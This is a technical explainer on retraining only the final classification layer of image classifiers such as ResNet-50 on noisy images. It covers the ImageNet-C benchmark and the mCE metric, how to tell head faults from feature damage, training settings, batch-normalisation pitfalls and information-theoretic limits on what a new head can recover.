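# Retraining only the classification head on noisy images: what it repairs and what it does not

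## Feature extractors, classification heads and the measurement of robustness

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish" or "great white shark". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes on labelled pictures. The usual training collection is ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A network that does well on clean photographs often fails on noisy, blurred, foggy or heavily compressed ones in which a person can still recognise the object. One repair that takes little computation is to retrain only the last layer, or the last few, on distorted copies of the labelled pictures and leave the rest of the network unchanged. How well this works depends on where in the network the failure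 happens.

For this purpose a classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, written φ, comprises every layer up to the ones that assign classes. It turns an image x into a list of numbers φ(x), the image's features. The head turns those features into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. In most modern networks the head is a single linear layer:

$$\text{scores} = W\varphi(x) + b$$

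W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b holds one constant per class. A feature with a large positive weight in the goldfish row raises the goldfish score, and one with weight zero does not affect it. Head retraining changes W and b but keeps the feature extractor frozen, meaning its weights are not updated. A noisy picture therefore has the same features before and after retraining. If noise gives a goldfish picture and a shark picture the same features, no choice of W and b can separate them.

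The classification head is a small part of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015 that is still a common test case. *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, from the widely used PyTorch software library, defines the head as one linear layer from 2,048 features to 1,000 classes. Its 2,048,000 weights and 1,000 constants make up 8% of the network's 25,557,032 parameters. ResNet-50 models can have different extractors, depending on how they were trained. PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation lists two sets of trained weights for the architecture. One has a clean accuracy (the share of undistorted test images classified correctly) of 76.1%, and the other, from a newer training recipe, has 80.9%.

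Older networks can have much larger heads. VGG-16, from 2014, ends in three fully connected layers, which hold about 124 million of its 138 million parameters. Retraining "the final layers" of VGG-16 can therefore mean adjusting 3% of its parameters, if only the last layer is retrained, or nearly 90%, if all three are. A head with several layers can also build new features from the old ones, which a single linear layer cannot do, so results about linear heads do not necessarily apply to it.

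A distortion here is a change to an image that leaves its label true. Much of the literature calls it a corruption. Machine-learning researchers use "noise" for wrong labels as well as for image distortions, though the two problems have different remedies. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) distinguish them in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* and attribute label noise to inexpert annotators, ambiguous pictures or labels that another model guessed. A grainy photograph of a goldfish labelled "goldfish" is a noisy image, while a perfect photograph of a goldfish labelled "shark" has label noise.

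Distortion changes an image's pixels, which changes its features, but the head still applies weights suited to the features of clean images. The answer is wrong once another class scores higher than the right one. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine distortions at varying strengths and measured how far each image's features moved in six large feature extractors from OpenAI's CLIP family and Meta's DINOv2 family. Average accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the movement grew. Glass blur, for instance, reduced the accuracy of one ImageNet classifier by 9.4%. That classifier used no labelled training images, because CLIP can build a head from text, with the encoding of a phrase such as "a photo of a goldfish" serving as the row of W for that class.

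### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

The standard measuring instrument is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by running ImageNet's validation images through 15 distortion algorithms:

- Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur
- snow, frost, fog and brightness
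- contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each algorithm runs at five severities, producing 75 distorted versions of the same test. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes. It has 19 distortions because it includes four that Hendrycks and Dietterich reserved for tuning on ImageNet.

The distortions differ greatly in difficulty. For a CLIP classifier, *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies on ImageNet-C from 55.0% under brightness changes down to 13.0% under Gaussian noise, with an average of 25.7%. Severity also matters. In *SwordBench* (2026), Gaussian noise visibly lowers CLIP's accuracy from severity 3 upwards, and shot noise does so from severity 4. The benchmark omits severity 5 because the object is often no longer visible. Changing the network therefore cannot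 fix some of the errors on ImageNet-C, because the image no longer contains the information needed to recognize the object.

To put unequal distortions on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Take one distortion, and write $e_1$ to $e_5$ for the shares of images that the network gets wrong at the five severities, and $a_1$ to $a_5$ for AlexNet's shares. The corruption error for that distortion is

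$$\frac{e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + e_4 + e_5}{a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4 + a_5}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 distortions, written as a percentage. Lower is better. Suppose that under fog a network gets 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% of images wrong at the five severities, and that AlexNet gets 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100% wrong. The sums are 250 and 400, so the corruption error for fog is 62.5%. An mCE of 62.5 would not mean that the network fails on 62.5% of distorted images; it would mean that, taking the distortions together, the network makes a little under two thirds of AlexNet's errors.

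For the original ResNet-50, Hendrycks and Dietterich report corruption errors of 80, 82 and 83 for the three kinds of noise; 75, 89, 78 and 80 for the blurs; 78, 75, 66 and 57 for snow, frost, fog and brightness; and 71, 85, 77 and 77 for the remaining four corruptions. The mean of these 15 values is 76.9, which differs from the published mCE of 76.7 because of rounding.

Suppose, using the same figures, that a new head retrained on noisy images brought all three noise entries down to 50 and changed nothing else. The total would fall by 95, but the mCE would fall by only 6.3 points because it averages all the entries. A large gain on noise therefore looks small in the mCE, and a modest fall in mCE may come from only one family of distortions. It is better to read the entries separately when the retraining used only one kind of distortion.

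A network can make fewer mistakes on distorted images because it is more accurate overall, without being any less sensitive to distortion. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its distorted error before taking the ratio. ResNet-50's relative mCE was 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100, although its ordinary mCE was 23 points lower. Most of the apparent gain in robustness from AlexNet in 2012 to ResNet-50 in 2015 therefore came from better accuracy on clean images.

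ResNet-50's 76.7 no longer represents current feature extractors. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a Meta extractor with about 7 billion weights, reports a figure of 19.6 for it, and compares it with several rivals.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50, original weights | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| EVA-CLIP, 18 billion weights | 87.9 | 33.0 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 |
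| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 |

The comparison with ResNet-50 is not exact, because the newer models worked on images enlarged to 448 or 512 pixels a side. To obtain the new scores, Meta's researchers froze each extractor's features and trained a linear head on clean ImageNet for ten epochs (passes through the training set). Random cropping was the only augmentation, so none of the heads had trained on deliberately distorted images. The difference between 33.0 and 19.6 therefore comes from the extractors. Size and clean accuracy alone do not explain it, since EVA-CLIP is the largest model in the table and beats DINOv2 on clean images. Wang and colleagues likewise found that larger models gain little robustness for the extra resources they use.

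It is unclear how much of this progress is robustness in the sense that ImageNet-C originally tested. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that image collections gathered from the web contain many blurred, grainy and JPEG-compressed images, so a model trained on them has probably been exposed to most of the ImageNet-C distortions. They constructed six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as mosaics of small substitute pictures, and found that models with similar ImageNet-C scores differed widely on the new test. The best models still matched or beat the best human observers on it, so familiarity with the distortions does not explain all of the progress.

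### Four things called robustness

Researchers use one word for at least four properties, and a retrained head may have one of them without the others.

Robustness to random distortion is a classifier's average accuracy on test images altered by distortions drawn at random from a set C. Hendrycks and Dietterich write this as $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}[\mathbb{P}(f(c(x))=y)]$, where f is the classifier, c is a distortion, x is a test image and y is its true label. If the retraining data included the same distortions, a high score shows that the head has adapted to them, but it doesn't show how the head performs on others.

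Measuring robustness to unseen distortions requires test distortions that were not used in training, which is why Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on ImageNet-C's own distortions. *BIRD* (2025) trains on 15 distortions and tests on four others: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The test distortions also need to differ enough from the training ones, and speckle noise is fairly similar to Gaussian noise. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on particular distortions did not carry over to new ones.

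A perfectly sharp image can still mislead a network if it contains a spurious feature, a property that goes with the label in the training data without determining it. In Waterbirds, a standard test set, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can score well in training by relying on the background and then fail on a duck in a forest. A new head might help here because it can put zero weight on the background features. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) found that after such retraining, 65% of the head's weights were zero on Waterbirds and 96% on a set of skin images. With pixel noise, there is no obvious set of features to ignore, because the noise can disturb the features that identify the bird along with all the rest. A head that ignored every disturbed feature might have none left to use.

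Robustness to deliberate attack is a worst-case measure. An attacker computes a small change δ for a particular image and network, and the network is robust on that image only if its answer stays right for every δ below some size b. Average accuracy under random noise can be much higher than this worst-case accuracy. A classifier that labels each image correctly under 99 of every 100 random noise patterns scores 99% on average, but 0% against an attacker who can always find a pattern that causes an error.

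### Two diagnoses

A classifier may fail on a distorted image that people can still recognise for two reasons. The features may still hold the class information, but the head, which was fitted to clean images, maps them to the wrong class. Or the features themselves may be damaged, so that the information is lost before it reaches the head. Retraining the head can correct the first problem, but with damaged features it can only make better use of the information that remains.

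In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) argued that the head misreads usable features. They trained a ResNet-50 on images from several domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and froze it. They then trained a linear head on labelled images that included some from the test domain, an advantage they called cheating. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods. It usually came close to that of a whole network trained with the same advantage, though it was about 5 points lower on a few domains. Retraining the head worked poorly on pretrained features that had not been further trained on the several domains, so having many features to choose from does not by itself explain the result. This is good evidence about changes of style, but it can't be assumed to hold for distortion, because heavy noise can erase the outlines that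 remain clear in a cartoon dog.

For damaged features, the most direct measurements come from Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*. They computed the spread of CLIP's features on CIFAR-100-C, the hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10-C, under 75 distorted settings and one clean one. As severity rose, the features of all images drew together, and so did the average features of different classes. The spread between classes had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. In their mathematical model of the effect, this spread tends to

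$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + d_{\text{irr}} + s^2\|\delta\|^2 + s^2 d_{\text{noise}}}$$

where μ is the part of the features that identifies the class, $d_{\text{irr}}$ counts the irrelevant features, s is the severity, δ is the systematic shift that the distortion adds (not an attacker's change, as above), and $d_{\text{noise}}$ counts the features that carry random noise. As s grows, the class signal becomes a smaller and smaller share of the whole.

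The class signal's share can shrink without the signal being lost, however. In this model the signal occupies its own coordinates, and the distortion scales it down by the same factor for every image, so a linear head that used only those coordinates would classify perfectly at any severity. The formula is therefore compatible with a head that misreads features that still contain the signal. The correlation of 0.98 does not settle the matter either, because it involves CLIP's accuracy rather than that of a new head trained on distorted images. The movement of features that Liu and colleagues measured is also ambiguous, because it will disrupt the old head whether or not the features have lost class information.

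In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on frozen features of clean CIFAR-10 images, taken from many points inside 15 large vision models, and tested them on five CIFAR-10-C distortions. As the distortions became more severe, the best features came from earlier in the network, and their advantage over last-layer features grew. This is consistent with the idea that later layers worsen the effect of distortion. But these classifiers, too, were trained only on clean images, and a head trained on noisy images might have performed better on last-layer features.

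Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision model on their own artificial distortions, and its accuracy on mosaics rose from 45.2% to 80.6%. The distorted pictures evidently contained the information needed for this improvement. But fine-tuning changes the features as well as the head, so the result does not show whether the original features also held that information.

Comparing three accuracies on the same distorted images can separate a fault in the head from a fault in the features. The first is measured with the old head, the second with a new head trained on distorted images over frozen features, and the third after full fine-tuning, in which every layer is trained on distorted images. If these were 40, 60 and 75%, the old head would account for 20 of the 35 recoverable points and the features for the other 15. This split is approximate because a linear head can miss information that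 a more complicated one would find, so 15 points is an upper estimate of what the features have lost relative to full fine-tuning.

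## How the retraining is done: noise, schedule and settings

Head retraining usually follows seven steps:

1. Load the weights of a network trained on clean images.
2. Freeze the feature extractor by blocking updates to its weights and setting it to test mode.
3. Take a batch of labelled training images, often 256. Leave some of them clean. For each of the others, draw a distortion and a strength at random and apply it.
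4. Run the batch through the extractor to get features, and through the head to get scores.
5. Compute the loss, a measure of how wrong the scores are, and change W and b slightly to reduce it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a chosen number of epochs, or until the loss stops falling.
7. Test the network with its new head on clean images and on distorted ones.

The loss is nearly always cross-entropy. With $s_k$ for the score of class k and y for the true class, it turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the right one:

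$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \ell = -\log p_y$$

A head that gives a noisy goldfish picture a 0.9 probability of being a goldfish has a loss of 0.11 on it. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6. If α is the share of distorted images and c a randomly drawn distortion, retraining looks for the W and b that minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(W\varphi(x)+b,\,y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(W\varphi(c(x))+b,\,y)\big]$$

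For one image with features φ, each update changes row k of W by $-\eta\,(p_k - t_k)\,\varphi$, where η is the learning rate, $p_k$ is the probability the head gives class k, and $t_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other. If the head gives the noisy goldfish image a probability of 0.3 for goldfish and 0.6 for shark, the update adds 0.7ηφ to the goldfish row and subtracts 0.6ηφ from the shark row.

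### The closest published experiments

No study found so far applies exactly this procedure to noisy copies of the full ImageNet training set, although one may exist. The nearest match, *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020), used much smaller images. It replaced the output layer of a pretrained network with several new layers and trained on images with added Gaussian noise. On CIFAR, a network trained on noise of variance 0.05 classified about 85% of images correctly over a range of noise levels, including clean images, while a comparison network scored below 65% at that variance. The design allowed the pretrained layers to be frozen, but the 85% result comes from a version described as "fine-tuned", so those layers may have changed too.

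Other experiments froze different layers. *Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain* (2015) froze the fully connected layers and trained only the convolutional layers on noisy images. Accuracy rose considerably, most of all under strong noise. *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) retrained the first few layers on blurred and noisy images, and also reported better accuracy. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, froze the early layers of a ResNet-50 partway through its original training, which used only clean images, and continued training the later ones. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was 42.5%, against 39.2% for the standard network.

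Two studies that trained every layer on noise are the best guide to the settings, which they describe in detail. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, gave ImageNet-trained networks a new last layer and fine-tuned them on noisy or blurred images. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, fine-tuned PyTorch's ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet and raised its ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.2% to 49.4%. Because the features changed in both studies, neither result shows how much retraining the head alone would improve accuracy.

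### Choosing the settings

The first decision is how strong to make the noise, and a common intuition is to cover the range expected at test time. Dodge and Karam drew the standard deviation of their Gaussian noise uniformly between 0 and 100 for each image. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as is usual, that is 0 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has standard deviations of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 on that scale, so the two ranges nearly coincide.

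Rusak and colleagues treated the standard deviation σ of the noise as a setting to tune. The best single value for ResNet-50 was about 0.5, stronger than any of the five values in ImageNet-C. Matching the test by drawing σ from those five values gave higher accuracy on Gaussian noise (67% against 58%) but lower accuracy on the 12 distortions that are not noise (45.2% against 47.1%). Too much noise can also do harm. They point out that an earlier study, which found no benefit on unfamiliar distortions, had used far stronger noise.

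The optimal noise strength of σ = 0.5 may not apply to head retraining. When every layer is trained, the early layers can learn to filter out noise, but a frozen extractor cannot. At σ = 0.5, the head may therefore be fitting features that hold little information about the class. The best strength for head retraining could be lower, and it probably differs between extractors.

Adding the noise at the wrong step can also make it several times weaker than intended. Software usually standardises images before passing them to an ImageNet network, by subtracting an average colour and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225. Rusak and colleagues added the noise first, clipped the result to the range from 0 to 1, and then standardised it. Noise of σ = 0.5 added after standardisation is equivalent to only 0.11 on the original scale, which is between the two mildest levels of Gaussian noise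 in ImageNet-C.

Half the images in each batch usually stay clean. Dodge and Karam did this to protect clean accuracy, as did Rusak and colleagues, whose clean accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%. The share of noisy images, α, matters more for a linear head, because it has to classify clean and noisy images with the same W and b and cannot change the features to bring the two closer together. Raising α favours noisy images wherever their best weights differ from those for clean ones. A half is a reasonable guess when both matter equally, but a higher share suits a camera that nearly always produces grainy pictures.

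Rusak and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.001, the rate at which the network's original training had ended. Cutting it tenfold once progress stopped helped greatly, but a second cut added nothing. Varying the batch size between 50 and 100 made little difference. In full fine-tuning, a low learning rate is the cautious choice because large steps can destroy what the pretrained layers have learned. In head retraining the extractor is frozen, so a rate copied from full fine-tuning may be needlessly low. Dodge and Karam used 0.001 for the pretrained layers and set the rate of their new last layer separately.

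The head can start from its old weights or from new ones. It needs new weights if the list of classes changes. For noisy ImageNet the list stays the same, and the old head is a good starting point because it already classifies clean images well. A head with all weights at zero gives each of the 1,000 classes a probability of 0.001, which is a loss of 6.9, and its first updates go towards relearning what the old head contained. If training stops early, the old head will be only partly adapted to noisy images, while the new one may still be poor on both clean and noisy images.

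Practitioners also choose which of the extractor's layers feeds the head. Most use the last one, but *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that features from earlier layers often work better when the test images differ from the training images.

### Why a few epochs can be enough

A linear head needs little training for a mathematical reason. Its loss on one image is

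$$\ell = \log \sum_j e^{s_j} - s_y$$

The features are fixed, so every score is a linear function of the head's weights and constants. The loss is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of these scores, minus a linear term, averaged over images and distortions. This makes it convex, meaning that the head halfway between any two heads has a loss no higher than the average of theirs. A convex loss has no local minimum above the lowest possible value, so training can't get stuck in one. With a suitable learning rate and enough updates, a fresh head and the old one approach the same minimum loss.

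A few epochs also contain many updates. With 256 images in a batch, one pass through ImageNet updates the head about 5,000 times, and five passes update it about 25,000 times.

Convexity does not guarantee that 25,000 updates are enough for the head to converge. If some combinations of features vary much more than others, the learning rate has to be low enough for those that vary most, so the head learns slowly from those that vary least. Bao and colleagues found that noise shrinks the differences between classes that the head has to learn, which may slow learning further.

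One way to avoid the question of schedule is to change the loss. Bär, Houlsby and colleagues (2024), in *Frozen Feature Augmentation for Few-Shot Image Classification*, trained a linear classifier on frozen features by minimising squared error with a penalty λ on large weights. This has an exact solution. If the rows of Φ hold the features of the training images and the rows of Y their labels, with a 1 in the column of the true class and 0 elsewhere, then

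$$W^\top = (\Phi^\top\Phi + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Phi^\top Y$$

The ridge regression formula has no learning rate or number of epochs, so only λ needs tuning. The same formula would work for noisy images. For ResNet-50, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, and a program can add each noisy image's contribution to it and then discard that image's features. The resulting head can't be undertrained, but it may be somewhat better or worse than one trained with cross-entropy, because the formula minimizes squared error instead.

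None of this holds for a head with several layers, because its scores depend on products of weights from different layers, and these products make the training loss non-convex. For example, a head might multiply a feature by $w_1$ and the result by $w_2$, where the right answer requires $w_1w_2 = 1$. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both perfect, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), always outputs zero. With thousands of such weights, the result can depend on the starting point, the learning rate and the order of the images. This applies to the three-layer head of VGG-16 and to the new layers in *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*.

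Bär and colleagues trained both a linear classifier and a small attention-based head, which weighs the features of different parts of the image. They searched 100 combinations of batch size, learning rate and number of steps for the attention head. With one training image per ImageNet class, it reached 57.9% accuracy on clean test images, against 66.5% for the linear classifier. With 25 images per class, it was slightly ahead, at 83.2% against 82.4%. A larger head can therefore do better, but it needs more data and tuning, so five epochs at a guessed learning rate are a weak test of it.

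### A five-epoch failure and how to read it

In the ImageNet-C paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for five epochs with stability training, which penalises the network when its output on a noisy image differs from its output on the clean original. They tried three strengths of uniform noise and three weights for the penalty. All nine combinations had a higher (worse) mCE than the 76.7 of the network before fine-tuning, and robustness to unfamiliar kinds of noise did not improve either. The only improvement was that small changes to an image altered the network's answer slightly less often, at 57% of AlexNet's rate instead of 58%.

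Hendrycks and Dietterich almost certainly trained the whole network here. They write that they fine-tuned "a ResNet-50" without listing layers, whereas they name the last layer in a separate experiment where they retrained only that layer. The failure is therefore not direct evidence about retraining only the head. It is more useful as an example of how much settings matter, because Rusak and colleagues later trained the same architecture on noise and got the opposite result.

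| Training of ResNet-50 | Noise | Target for noisy images | Epochs | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | none | none | none | 76.7 |
| Stability training, Hendrycks and Dietterich | uniform, limits of at most ±0.1 | network's output on the clean image | 5 | above 76.7 |
| Speckle noise, Rusak and colleagues | stronger on brighter pixels | true label | 10 | 68 |
| Gaussian noise, Rusak and colleagues | σ = 0.5 | true label | 30 to 90 | 64 |

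Weak noise explains the failure at least as well as the short schedule does. Uniform noise with limits of ±0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.1/√3, or 0.058. If Hendrycks and Dietterich measured pixels from 0 to 1, their strongest training noise was weaker than the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C and about a ninth as strong as Rusak and colleagues' best setting. The table also shows that the training target differed. Five epochs of fine-tuning the whole network on images with locally equalised contrast, with the test images treated the same way, were enough to bring the mCE down to 74.5.

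If the research had stopped in 2019, one might have concluded that noise training does not help a ResNet-50. A null result from guessed settings means little until someone has tried others. Guessed settings are less of a problem when the result is a gain. A better noise strength or a longer run might have produced a larger gain, so the reported figure is a lower estimate of what the method can do.

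Undertraining also distorts the comparison of the old head, a new head and full fine-tuning. An undertrained new head scores too low, and the shortfall looks like damage to the features. Undertraining is simple to check for in a linear head. The training loss should have levelled off, doubling the number of epochs should change little, and heads trained from the old weights and from fresh weights should reach nearly the same loss. If any of these checks fails, the results reflect the training schedule as well as the features.

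Tuning can also bias results upwards. Rusak and colleagues chose σ by accuracy on ImageNet-C, the same benchmark they report, so their best figure is slightly inflated. Someone retraining a head can avoid this by choosing settings on the four distortions that Hendrycks and Dietterich reserved for tuning, then running the main test once at the end.

### Computing cost and stored features

Freezing the extractor saves less computation than the head's small size suggests, because every new noisy copy of an image still has to go through the extractor. Processing one image with ResNet-50 takes about 4 billion multiplications, of which the head accounts for 2 million. Head retraining skips the extractor's backward pass, which computes the changes to its weights and typically takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An epoch of head retraining on new noise therefore takes roughly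 a third as much computation as an epoch of full fine-tuning.

Measured speeds have a similar ratio. In *Learning from Offline Foundation Features with Tensor Augmentations*, Konuk, Matsoukas and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on top of Meta's DINOv2 extractors. With the largest extractor, training processed 14 images a second when only a linear head was trained and 6 when the extractor was trained too. At those speeds, one pass through ImageNet would take about 25 hours for the head alone and 59 hours for both. The saving in memory was far larger, with 7.2 gigabytes used instead of 345.2, because full training must store every layer's outputs for the backward pass.

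Retraining the head on clean images can take much less computation. The features never change, so a program can compute them once, store them and train the head on the stored numbers. For ResNet-50, 2,048 features for each of 1.28 million images take up 10.5 gigabytes at four bytes a number, which fits in the memory of many computers. Retraining can then take minutes, as Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) reported in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* for their work on misleading backgrounds and textures.

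Random noise undermines this saving, because each new noise pattern gives new features. One compromise is to give each image a single, fixed noise pattern. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) kept each image's distortion the same in every epoch and trained linear classifiers on frozen features. It did this to compare ways of training extractors, but the same method would make it possible to store features for one noisy copy of ImageNet alongside the clean ones, taking 21 gigabytes in total for ResNet-50. The head would train on only one noise pattern per image, but more than a million images would still provide a great variety of patterns, so fixing the noise may do little harm to a linear head. A larger head could more easily memorise particular noisy images.

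Another workaround is to distort the stored features. In LOFF-TA, Konuk and colleagues run each clean image through the extractor once and store the features of every patch as a small grid. During training they flip, crop, rotate or shear the grid, add Gaussian noise to it, and feed it to a classifier. On the largest extractor, this was up to 37 times faster than full fine-tuning and used up to 26 times less memory. Compared with a linear head on the same frozen extractor, it was about 16 times faster but needed more memory (13.2 gigabytes against 7.2), because the classifier was a complete small vision network, DeiT-S. The datasets had at most about 50,000 images, and none of the tests used distorted images.

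Bär and colleagues similarly applied image operations to stored features. They rescaled the features to run from 0 to 1, as pixel values do, applied an operation such as a change of brightness, and scaled them back. Changing brightness worked best, adding 4.8 points to the attention head's accuracy with one training image per class. The gain shrank to 1.1 points with five images per class and 0.1 with 25. Rotation, shearing and shifting always lowered accuracy. Full ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class, so these operations would probably do little there, even for clean accuracy.

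Neither method reproduces the effect of noise in the picture, and for a linear head the reason can be stated exactly. Suppose one adds independent Gaussian noise ε with variance τ² to each stored feature and trains with squared error. On average the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|W(\varphi+\varepsilon)+b-y\|^2 = \|W\varphi+b-y\|^2 + \tau^2\|W\|^2$$

where y now stands for the list of target scores. The noise has become a penalty on large weights, the same kind that λ imposed in the exact solution. It tells the head nothing about which features grain disturbs. Real pixel noise affects some features more than others, moves several of them together, and can shift their average. Learning to compensate for that pattern is the whole purpose of retraining on noisy images.

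Konuk and colleagues point out that an extractor is not linear, so rotating its features differs from rotating the picture. To measure the effect, they compared feature augmentation with ordinary image augmentation, using the same frozen extractor and DeiT-S classifier. With the smaller DINOv2 extractor, image augmentation was 2.7 points better on a set of car models and 2.1 points better on dog breeds, with no difference on two other sets. Adding Gaussian noise to the features improved results by only 0.1 to 0.2 points in their tests. For retraining against noise, storing noisy pictures is a safer way to save computation than augmenting stored features.

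### Batch normalisation: a frozen extractor that still changes

Many networks, ResNet-50 among them, contain batch normalisation layers, which can change an extractor even when all its weights are frozen. Such a layer takes each of its inputs x, subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ (here a property of the layer's inputs, not of added noise):

$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

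γ and β are ordinary weights, and freezing stops them from changing. μ and σ are not weights. In training mode the layer computes them from the current batch and also updates a stored running average. In test mode it uses the stored values. If someone blocks updates to the weights but leaves the network in training mode, the stored values move towards those of the noisy images. With PyTorch's default setting each batch replaces a tenth of the old average, so after 44 batches less than 1% of the original statistics remains. At 256 images a batch, that happens within the first hundredth of an epoch.

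Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* that updating these statistics alone can make a network considerably more accurate on distorted images. They took trained networks and recomputed μ and σ from 32 unlabelled images for each distortion and severity in ImageNet-C, without changing any weights. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.7%, and its mCE fell from 76.7 to 64.9. Accuracy also rose from 35.4% to 45.5% for VGG-19 with batch normalisation, from 47.6% to 54.7% for DenseNet-161, and from 58.1% to 63.3% for a ResNet-50 already trained for robustness with two strong augmentation methods.

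The gain for the standard ResNet-50 nearly equals what Rusak and colleagues obtained by training every layer on Gaussian noise. An experimenter who forgot to switch the extractor to test mode could therefore credit a new head with an improvement that came from the batch-normalization statistics.

However, the 9.5 points are not an estimate of that error, because Benz and colleagues gave the network separate statistics for each distortion and severity, whereas retraining on mixed images leaves one compromise set for all of them. If half of each batch is clean and half has one kind of noise, the stored mean tends to the midpoint between the clean and noisy means. The stored variance tends to the average of the two variances plus a quarter of the squared difference between the means. Neither kind of image then gets the statistics that suit it, and clean accuracy may suffer. *Dynamic Batch Norm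 Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) likewise found that networks which update their statistics during use need many consecutive batches with the same distortion to adapt. The confusion is likely to be worst when retraining uses one distortion at one strength with no clean images, because this is closest to Benz and colleagues' conditions.

The remedy is to keep the extractor in test mode throughout retraining. In PyTorch, the command that puts a whole network into training mode also switches its batch normalisation layers, so the extractor has to be returned to test mode after every such command. A simple check is to confirm that the features of one fixed picture are identical before and after retraining. The problem does not arise for the original VGG-16, which has no batch normalisation, or for most vision transformers, which use layer normalisation instead. Layer normalisation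 computes its statistics from each image separately and stores none.

Benz and colleagues' result also makes it harder to say whether the failure lies in the head or in the features. They found that the features of noisy images were closer to those of the clean originals after the correction, at every severity. Part of ResNet-50's failure is thus a shift in the scale and average of values inside the network, which can be corrected without labels. A new linear head can compensate for such a shift in the final features because it has its own weights and constants, but it can't undo the errors that earlier shifts cause as they pass through the network's nonlinear layers.

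Full fine-tuning in training mode changes the batch-norm statistics, so some of its advantage over a new head may come from those statistics rather than from better weights. Testing the old head again, with the weights unchanged and the statistics recomputed on the distorted training images, would show how much.

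## What the mathematics allows a new head to recover

Even a fully converged head can use only the information in the frozen features. Its error therefore cannot fall below the Bayes error, which is the lowest error any classifier could achieve from the same input. With two classes, the best classifier assigns each input to the class that produces it more often, but it still makes mistakes when both classes can produce the same input.

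Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, prove that processing an input never lowers its Bayes error. Write $P_1p_1(x)$ for the probability that an image belongs to class 1 and looks like x, and $P_2p_2(x)$ for the same with class 2. The Bayes error is then

$$R^*(x) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\sum_x \big|P_1p_1(x) - P_2p_2(x)\big|$$

When processing maps several inputs to the same output, the differences between their two class probabilities are added before the absolute value is taken. Differences of opposite sign cancel, so the total of the absolute values can only shrink or stay the same. For example, suppose two pictures are equally common. One shows a goldfish 90% of the time and a shark otherwise, and the other shows a shark 90% of the time and a goldfish otherwise. A classifier that can tell the pictures apart can be right 90% of the time.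 If the extractor gives both pictures the same features, no head can do better than 50%.

The proof also covers random processing, in which one input can lead to many outputs. It therefore applies both to the noise n and to the extractor φ:

$$R^*(x) \le R^*(x+n) \le R^*(\varphi(x+n))$$

The noise itself causes any gap between the first two terms, and no network can close it. A gap between the last two comes from the extractor, so retraining the extractor might close it, but a new head can't.

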